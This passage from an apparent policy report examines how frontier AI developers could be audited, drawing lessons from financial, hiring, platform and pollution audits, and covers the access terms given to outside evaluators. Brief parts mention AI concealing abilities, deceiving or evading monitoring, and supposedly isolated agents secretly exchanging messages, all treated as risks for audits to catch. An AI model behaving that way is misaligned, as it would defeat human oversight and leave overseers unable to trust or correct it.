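| The developer ran the promised test before release | Dated logs and saved outputs | Yes, if the promise was specific |
| The right executive approved the release | Decision records and interviews | Yes |
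| Only named staff could copy the model's weights | Access lists and attempted break-ins | Yes, for the systems and period examined |
| The model failed a particular hacking task under stated conditions | A repeat of the test | Yes, as the result of that test |
| The model cannot help with a serious cyberattack | Failed attempts to make it help | No, because a better attempt might succeed |
| The model is safe | Nobody has agreed what would be enough | No |

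The claims about tests, approvals and access resemble those auditors examine under Section 404. The criteria are the developer's own rules, and the evidence is mostly records. Auditors already have experience with security, since developers hold certificates under general information-security standards. Writing in late 2025, however, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance extended to governance or to compliance with safety frameworks.

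*Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about a testing configuration unless the tester describes the set-up. For a particular hacking task, "the model can't carry out the attack" is too strong. An auditor can instead sign the statement that "the model failed in five attempts with 50 million tokens each and these tools", because another tester can check it. The reader then has to judge how closely the test resembled a real attack.

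Certifying safety itself would require knowing how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested. AISI said in December 2026 that developers cannot yet guarantee that their AI agents will always behave as intended. Auditors know less about the models than the developers do, so they can hardly offer that guarantee either.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. An assessor can do all three without concluding that a model is safe.

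However, the claims that are easiest to certify may not be the most useful. An auditor could correctly confirm that a developer ran R-Judge before every release, saved the results and obtained the right signatures. But if the developer's pass mark was 0.65, a program that always answered "unsafe" would also have passed, so the test would have protected nobody even though the records were in order.

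### Whether missing standards make theatre more likely

People who expect AI audits to be empty can point to this last example. Without outside criteria, almost any procedure can pass, and an auditor who thinks a test is poor has no rule to cite against it. The developer can also choose which test result to report. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each of five independent tests. A developer that runs all five and reports only the best result has an 83% chance of finding one that the model passes (1 − 0.7^5). An honest auditor could confirm the reported result without knowing about the other four tests.

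Without settled criteria, bad audits are also hard to detect. In the Wirecard case, the German regulator could compare EY's work with known duties. But if two AI auditors reach different conclusions, or one of them runs only a single cursory test, nobody can easily show that either did the job wrongly.

Others draw the opposite lesson from Section 404. Its auditors had criteria, and the PCAOB's detailed standard pushed many of them towards checklists. Experts with no checklist have to ask what could go wrong at the company they are auditing. A checklist written a month before the Hugging Face break-in is unlikely to have included a check for whether supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. But METR discovered those messages while investigating a known incident, and an auditor in an ordinary year has no such incident to start from.

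Open-ended work is also harder to game, which matters more for AI than for accounting because a developer can train a model to do well on a published test. The developer cannot easily prepare for an expert who is free to change the questions.

Both sides are partly right, because they worry about different failures. Section 404's detailed rules mostly produced over-documentation, whereas vague criteria make compliance theatre more likely, because a developer can then get a clean report whatever it does. Section 404 is therefore a good argument against prescribing AI auditors' procedures in detail, but a weak one against specifying what a developer must achieve. The PCAOB's 2007 reform gave auditors more freedom in their methods but kept the criteria.

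The lack of standards also weakens favorable findings more than unfavorable ones. If an expert gets a model to break into a well-defended network, that is clearly important even without an agreed definition of safety. But if the expert fails after trying for three weeks, the result is hard to interpret without some standard for how much effort is enough. Open-ended audits could therefore be quite good at finding dangers, yet provide little evidence of safety when they find none.

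This suggests that expert auditors should report what they did and found, and avoid an overall verdict where no suitable criteria exist, as accountants do when they carry out a list of agreed checks. Illinois asks for detailed findings but also requires a conclusion on whether the developer "substantially complied", and that conclusion is what most people will hear about.

### What the proposed remedies would settle

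The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues are the most developed attempt to say how much evidence an audit needs.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The model from outside, with some internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
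| 2 | Months at least | Internal documents, test logs and staff, and the model without its safeguards | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models and all relevant decisions | Elaborate deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything at level 3, with checks on the hardware itself | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

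Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They acknowledge that first-level work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, and finding enough qualified people could be harder. By loose estimates, a first-level audit of each major release, about three a year, would cost roughly $1 million to $2 million a year, which is less than half a percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered by the Illinois Act.

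The assurance levels would help readers distinguish a quick audit from a thorough one, but they don't specify what the developer had to achieve. Even very high assurance that senior staff "considered relevant evaluations" would be of little use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of accepting the company's, which partly addresses this problem. The criteria would be more neutral, although two auditors could still choose different ones.

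A standards board could make those choices for everyone. The body that Brundage and colleagues propose would write auditing standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It might begin with how much testing to require. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grows. A rule that testers must keep raising the budget until the model stops reaching harder tasks would stay useful longer than one that requires a fixed number of tokens.

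Any such board would have difficulty keeping up with new models. The PCAOB took about three years to replace its first standard on internal control. At one major release every 110 days, about ten generations of models would appear in that time. The PCAOB also never had to write accounting rules or a control framework, because other bodies had done so. If an AI board wrote only auditing standards, someone else would still have to decide how much help with a weapon is too much for a model to give.

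Several groups are working on parts of the problem. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance for third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together ten members, including Britain, the European Union, Japan and the United States, to develop internationally recognised ways of measuring advanced AI. Common methods would make results easier to compare, which addresses the test of reliability. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has published AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. The standard should help readers decide whether to trust an evaluator, though even a trustworthy evaluator can use an invalid test.

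The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. A company can be certified by showing that it has suitable policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. The standard does not limit what a model may be able to do, and ICAEW's objection to using general frameworks on their own seems to apply to it. European standards bodies are writing more detailed rules to support the EU's AI Act, but they missed their original 2025 deadline. Those rules mainly concern "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices, not catastrophic risks from frontier models.

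When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he announced an expert working group, whose 2025 report supported third-party assessment. The report offers principles for legislators, which would need much more work before an auditor could use them as criteria.

Research on AI auditing is at a similar stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* found that 65.5% of the 58 documents it reviewed proposed or discussed an approach to auditing AI systems without applying an existing one, and it counted more than 28 approaches. The review covers work up to 2024, so practice may have advanced since then, but at that point standard-setters would have had little established audit practice to adopt.

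A narrow standard seems the most achievable. It could name a few dangerous tasks, set a threshold for each, and require testers to continue until more effort stops improving the results, but let them choose their methods. An auditor who followed it could not certify that a model was safe. But two auditors examining the same model would be more likely to agree on whether it had crossed a threshold, and the developer would not have set that threshold.

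## Earlier technology audits that were required before standards existed

Legislators have ordered audits of technology before anyone agreed on how to do them. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union have published yearly audits since 2024. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the AI auditing field done after New York's vote but before its first audits, reported few widely adopted standards. The New York and EU audits resemble audits of AI developers more than Section 404 audits do, because the auditors examine automated systems and had nothing like accounting rules to apply. AI companies also hold voluntary security and management certificates, whose criteria existed before the audits but are quite general.

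### New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts job applicants. Every year, employers that use such software must have an independent auditor compare how it treats people of different sexes and racial groups. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. The expectation gap opened in the law's first summer, when news reports described the law as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist" (Gerchick, Encarnación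 and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies use the same program to score applicants out of 100. A company that rejects everyone below 70 needs an audit, but one that tells recruiters to give an interview slightly more weight than the score doesn't. Each company decides for itself whether it needs an audit, based on internal procedures that outsiders can't see.

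In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tried to find out how many employers complied. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit.

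The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell a company that ignores its duty from one that has no duty.

Employers also had a financial reason not to publish low ratios. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while publishing a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs much more. Several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry said that many tools score below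 that. Selective publication would explain the difference, but their study could not prove that it happened.

Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 44 reports, covering 116 audits by 11 auditors. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so employers did not publish only flattering results. This share is much higher than nine in 386 because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios. Missing data was the larger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

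Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, only 45 of 150 women advanced, and the ratio falls to 0.6. If it advanced all 50, the ratio rises to about 1.27. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. When they instead divided the missing applicants among the groups in proportion to the applicants whose group was known, the share fell to 28%.

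Some auditors used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the law allows when an employer has too little real data. At least one audit used scores from a random-number function, which cannot show whether the hiring tool discriminates. An employer could also rely on an audit that used little or no data from its own hiring.

One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Critics call this kind of audit "audit-washing". The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* defines the term as using an inadequate audit to give false assurance about a practice that may be harmful or illegal. Like compliance theatre, audit-washing fails to lower a risk, but it also gives people a reason to stop worrying about it.

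The city did little to correct any of this. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, on the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller found that city operators misrouted 75% of test calls about hiring software, which never reached the department. The department had identified one problem in the 32 published audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

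The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". City reviewers had not used the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so part of the failure was due to carelessness rather than a lack of standards. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

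Missing standards contributed to the poor results. The city specified a formula but left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. But the law failed mainly because employers could decide that it didn't apply to them, and hardly anyone checked. Better audit standards would not have helped with the employers that never published an audit.

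Frontier AI developers would find that harder, because Illinois defines them by computing power and revenue. Their discretion lies in what their frameworks promise.

### The European Union's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content, harm to elections and harm to children's health (summarised in Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules. Like a frontier AI developer, each company assesses the dangers of its own product and chooses the safeguards, and an outsider then judges whether it has complied with the law.

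The Commission's final rules for the audits kept the requirement that auditors give reasonable assurance, as in a full financial audit, according to Deloitte's regulatory newsletter. But an auditor can't be confident that a platform has complied without knowing what compliance means. The DSA tells platforms to reduce risks to elections, for example, without specifying how much risk may remain. After its first audit, the social media company X cited uncertainty about the scope and meaning of the risk duties as one reason for rejecting its auditor's recommendations, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025).

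Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, had warned that traditional auditors would standardise the work and displace more ambitious technical methods. The reports resemble those from the first Section 404 audits. Google's (2025) report on its app store, for example, begins with management's own statement on compliance, followed by the accountants' assurance report.

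Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, looked for the criteria auditors used to reach their conclusions. For its audit of Facebook, EY copied its criteria from the text of the law and added Facebook managers' definitions of terms where they existed. The law requires platforms to decide users' complaints without "undue delay", which Facebook defined as 72 hours. EY's contract stated that EY would not give legal interpretations, so it could check whether Facebook met the 72-hour limit but not whether 72 hours was too long.

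Holznagel argues that auditors should say what the law requires, even if they disagree, because their disagreements would help regulators and companies settle on a standard. The auditors' caution is understandable, since the Commission or a court could later reject their interpretation. Publishing the companies' definitions was still useful. Readers learned, for example, that Facebook applied its rule against people who "frequently" post illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then blocked them for 24 hours.

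The duties on systemic risk received the weakest scrutiny. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that the auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process. Platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a "critical impact". Deloitte told Booking.com, and EY told Google Search, to write clearer policies on when a feature needs this assessment, but neither firm said that a particular feature should have had one.

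The auditors also avoided judging the algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of the site's algorithmic systems, which decide much of what people watch there. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording in other reports.

Yet the auditors were strict in some respects. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 19 of 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion in the second round. Only 6% of opinions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. Most platforms could still receive a negative overall opinion because a few failures seem to have been enough for one, and the auditors assess many duties (178 in the first round, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*).

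The most common failure in the second round concerned notices to people who report illegal content. The platform must promptly tell them what it decided and how to challenge the decision, and 43% of the reports gave a negative opinion on this duty. In the first round, by contrast, X was the only platform to receive a negative opinion on its systemic-risk duties. The auditors were therefore strictest where the law was most precise. Later enforcement makes it hard to believe that the difference arose because platforms were better at managing risks to society than at sending notices.

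### What regulators found at the audited platforms

In July 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress a record €550 million over unsafe and counterfeit goods, and ordered it to remedy its failure to assess and reduce systemic risks (Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The fine covered conduct until at least June 2025, so the problems existed during the first audit. But KPMG had declined to conclude whether AliExpress met its duties to assess and reduce those risks, because the Commission was already investigating.

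Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion on their main systemic-risk duties either, for the same reason. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in such cases, because the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 lets auditors skip a duty, and that an independent opinion matters most where a regulator already suspects a problem. The policy protected auditors from being wrong, but it also left their reports with no warning about AliExpress.

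X's auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the advice. It gave negative opinions on some of the risk duties while the Commission was investigating them. For example, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected the risks. X declined to act on these findings and then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, but still promised reasonable assurance in the audit report that X (2025) published. By KPMG's count, every conclusion BDO reached on an individual duty was positive, though some came with comments.

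Some of the apparent improvement between the two rounds may therefore come from X's change of auditor rather than better conduct. X is only one of 23 platforms, so this can't explain much of the overall trend, but it shows how a company that pays for its own audit can escape a critical auditor. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules.

The Commission also fined Temu, another Chinese marketplace, €200 million in 2026 for breaches similar to those at AliExpress. KPMG could find no published audit report for Temu as of December 2025. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA. TikTok can still contest the finding.

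A company may not change after a critical audit, because only a regulator can force it to. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub again refused to verify the ages of all its users, arguing that this would drive them to less safe sites and threaten their privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

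### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 certify

Business customers often ask AI companies for a SOC 2 report, which contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls over its systems and data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The company also writes the system description that the auditor examines. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

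At an AI developer, the auditor might pick a sample of former employees and check that the company closed their accounts. This check helps protect customers' data, and perhaps the model weights if the company included them in the system description. It provides no evidence about how the model will respond when someone asks for help with a weapon.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers more of the company but is less specific. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier checks the company each year. The company decides which controls on the standard's list apply to it and must justify leaving out the rest. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received a certificate from Schellman, which Desai runs. A certifier might confirm that a developer assessed the effects of a new product and that the right manager approved the assessment. If the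 developer judged a danger acceptable in that assessment, the certificate doesn't mean that the certifier agreed.

These certificates suggest that outsiders can routinely audit technology companies when the subject is narrow enough. The Illinois audit resembles them where it examines internal controls. But it also compares developers with their own frameworks, and the precedent for that is less encouraging. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires privacy assessments after a company has violated its users' privacy, and the German Marshall Fund explains that the assessors compare the company with its own goals rather than an outside standard. One assessment suggested that Google had complied perfectly, although several courts had ruled against its services during the same period, in some cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

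### How well these cases predict AI audits

| | New York hiring audits | EU platform audits | Illinois AI audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | The employer, in practice | The European Commission | Legislators, through limits on computing power and revenue |
| What the auditor reports | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | An opinion on each duty | Substantial compliance and any material deviations |
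| Who gives vague duties a meaning | The auditor, within a set formula | Usually the platform | The developer, in its framework |
| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

The EU's DSA audits are the best guide to what auditors do without settled criteria, and they involve some of the same companies. Google, Meta and xAI, which owns X, all signed the White House accord and have platforms that DSA auditors already examine. In the first years of Section 404, auditors tested too much. Under the DSA, they tested specific duties strictly but were reluctant to judge the broad duties that mattered most. If AI auditors act like the DSA auditors, they will catch a developer that skipped a promised test but say little about whether the tests it ran were any good.

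These two cases support the pessimistic forecast better than Section 404 does, but they change what it predicts. The main danger is that an audit will avoid the hardest question, rather than that it will create too much paperwork. Neither case shows that the audits had no effect on conduct, because nobody has compared audited companies with similar exempt ones, as Iliev did for Section 404. Researchers are also more likely to study laws that seem to be going wrong, so these cases may not be typical.

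FTI worked under the same vague law as the other auditors and still reached negative conclusions on systemic risk, which is evidence that missing standards do not make empty audits inevitable. X may have been worse than other platforms, which would have made those conclusions easier to reach. But FTI also explained some of its measures, such as the readability tests it used to judge whether X's terms were clear. Technical organisations such as METR may be more willing than accounting firms to examine the product itself, though they have less experience of giving formal opinions that others rely on.

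Hiring software makes thousands of decisions, so an auditor with good data can count how it treats each group, but an AI auditor can't count catastrophes in the same way. The possible harm from AI is also greater, which is a reason for auditors to take more care but could make them more inclined to withhold an opinion, as the platform auditors did.

The DSA audits of ChatGPT will be a closer test. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million users in the EU (Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by the end of December 2026, and the yearly audits will follow. They will cover risks such as illegal content and harm to children, rather than the catastrophes defined in Illinois law. But an auditor will have to decide whether a frontier developer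 has properly assessed the risks of its own chatbot, probably before anyone publishes an Illinois report.

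## Who pays the auditor and who inspects the work

X could replace FTI after a critical audit because it chose and paid its own auditor, as most audited companies do. This arrangement gives an auditor a reason to be lenient, since a critical report may cost it next year's fee. In finance, legislators responded with rules on independence and, from 2002, a public body that inspects auditors' work. Frontier AI developers also choose their evaluators, but no public body inspects those evaluators.

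### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Andersen removed Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at the firm who had objected to some of Enron's methods, from Enron matters after the client complained. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for the previous few years by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed.

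Enron paid Andersen less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so a scandal could hurt the firm far more than losing Enron would. But the Houston partners who ran the audit depended heavily on Enron. A firm's reputation gives it a reason to be honest, but that reason is weaker for people whose careers depend on one client, and it disappears if outsiders never find out that an audit was bad.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made lead partners rotate off a client after five years, and gave the power to hire the auditor to the board's audit committee instead of the managers. But the company still pays the auditor. Since every listed company in America does this, it is hard to tell from financial data what would happen if someone else paid.

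### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants that could pollute heavily must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the regulator on 473 of these plants. About half of the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers also repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

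Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (the dust and soot in chimney smoke), but in the back-checks 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing a number that would pass.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. The difference remained among auditors who worked under both systems, so the new system did not simply attract more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of that reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk that an honest report would lead the regulator to close them or cut off their electricity.

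The experiment is much stronger evidence about payment than Enron's collapse, but the researchers changed several things at once. It can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. An AI regulator that copied only central payment might get a much smaller effect.

Back-checks also require something that a second person can measure again. A chimney's emissions stay roughly the same from one day to the next, but two honest teams can get different results from the same AI model if they use different tools and budgets. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, on the need for expert evaluators and repeatable tests as well as access. For now, a back-check would work only for claims about a single, fully described test.

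### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

The PCAOB checks the work of financial auditors. Every year, its inspectors visit firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and they visit other firms at least once every three years. They choose some audits for their risk and others at random, then read the auditor's files and question its staff. At the pump company, they might ask whether the auditor repeated the review of 25 contracts or only looked for the accountant's initials.

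In 2024 the inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits they examined, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms the rate was 20%, down from 26%. The companies' accounts were not necessarily wrong, since an auditor who never counts the bakery's stock has done a deficient audit even if the owner's figure is correct. The rates overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors tend to select audits that are more likely to have problems.

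Inspection seems to improve audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, which let the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compare auditors open to inspection with those that were not. His 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report material weaknesses. Countries that refuse inspection may differ in other ways too, but the result fits the one from Gujarat.

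A firm that knows which of its audits will be inspected only has to do those properly. In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections, hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to examine. A PCAOB employee later leaked more lists. KPMG partners used the information to review and improve the files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the SEC fined the firm $50 million for this and for cheating by its staff on internal training tests.

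The other failure is slow enforcement after inspectors find problems. In May 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm whose clients included Trump Media, over failures that affected more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, the firm's staff had copied files from earlier audits, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accept a permanent ban. PCAOB inspectors had already found deficiencies in the firm's audits, yet it continued to sign opinions. Clients that want a cheap audit opinion may not care about a bad inspection report, so an inspector also needs someone willing to revoke a firm's licence quickly.

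The PCAOB's position has become less secure. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. The SEC then replaced the board's chair. In January 2026, after cutting the board's budget by about 9%, it appointed a new chairman and three other new members. The board still inspects auditors, but these events show how much such a body depends on whoever appoints its members.

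### The terms for evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In mid-2026, AI developers could still decide whether the public read an evaluator's findings. When METR (2026) published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required approval of the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review of its August risk report, though it made no redactions and they kept all their conclusions.

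In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". The contracts took longer to agree on, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Another would have barred anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but make it harder for evaluators to compare developers.

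Anthropic published its arrangements in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI announced four outside groups a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of those groups have described their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
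|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with no announced end date | Six people for four months | An approved team for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, records and researchers | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
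| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Restrictions on using what employees say | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises the lack of a veto, the biggest change from the earlier terms. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower publication rights than METR.

The restriction on Apollo's use of employees' statements could matter a great deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rule that Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can't establish this from the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something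 and that the refusal limited its conclusions, but not what the refusal was about. A financial auditor in that position could not give a clean opinion, and Apollo's right to disclose the refusal serves a purpose similar to withholding one.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees, mainly those OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like" and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

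The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify by trade secrets alone. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will get only the findings about released models, even if the worst problem is in an internal one.

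### Unpaid evaluators still depend on the company

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access to models and free tokens. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot with OpenAI, which covers the computing costs. Neither evaluator receives the kind of fee that tempted Andersen's partners, but both still depend on the developers, because an evaluator whose reputation rests on seeing inside AI companies has something to lose if a company stops inviting it. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

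Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more familiar arrangement, in which Anthropic pays it for evaluation. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so it may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer even without an evaluation fee. American law bars accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies whose accounts they audit.

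Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under accountants' independence rules, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

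Gyges is right about authority, and pointing out that everyone in a small field knows everyone else doesn't adequately answer the criticism of METR's social ties. But if the argument is right, METR should go easy on Anthropic, and METR has since published several reports that can be used to check this.

### METR's findings on Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

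The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

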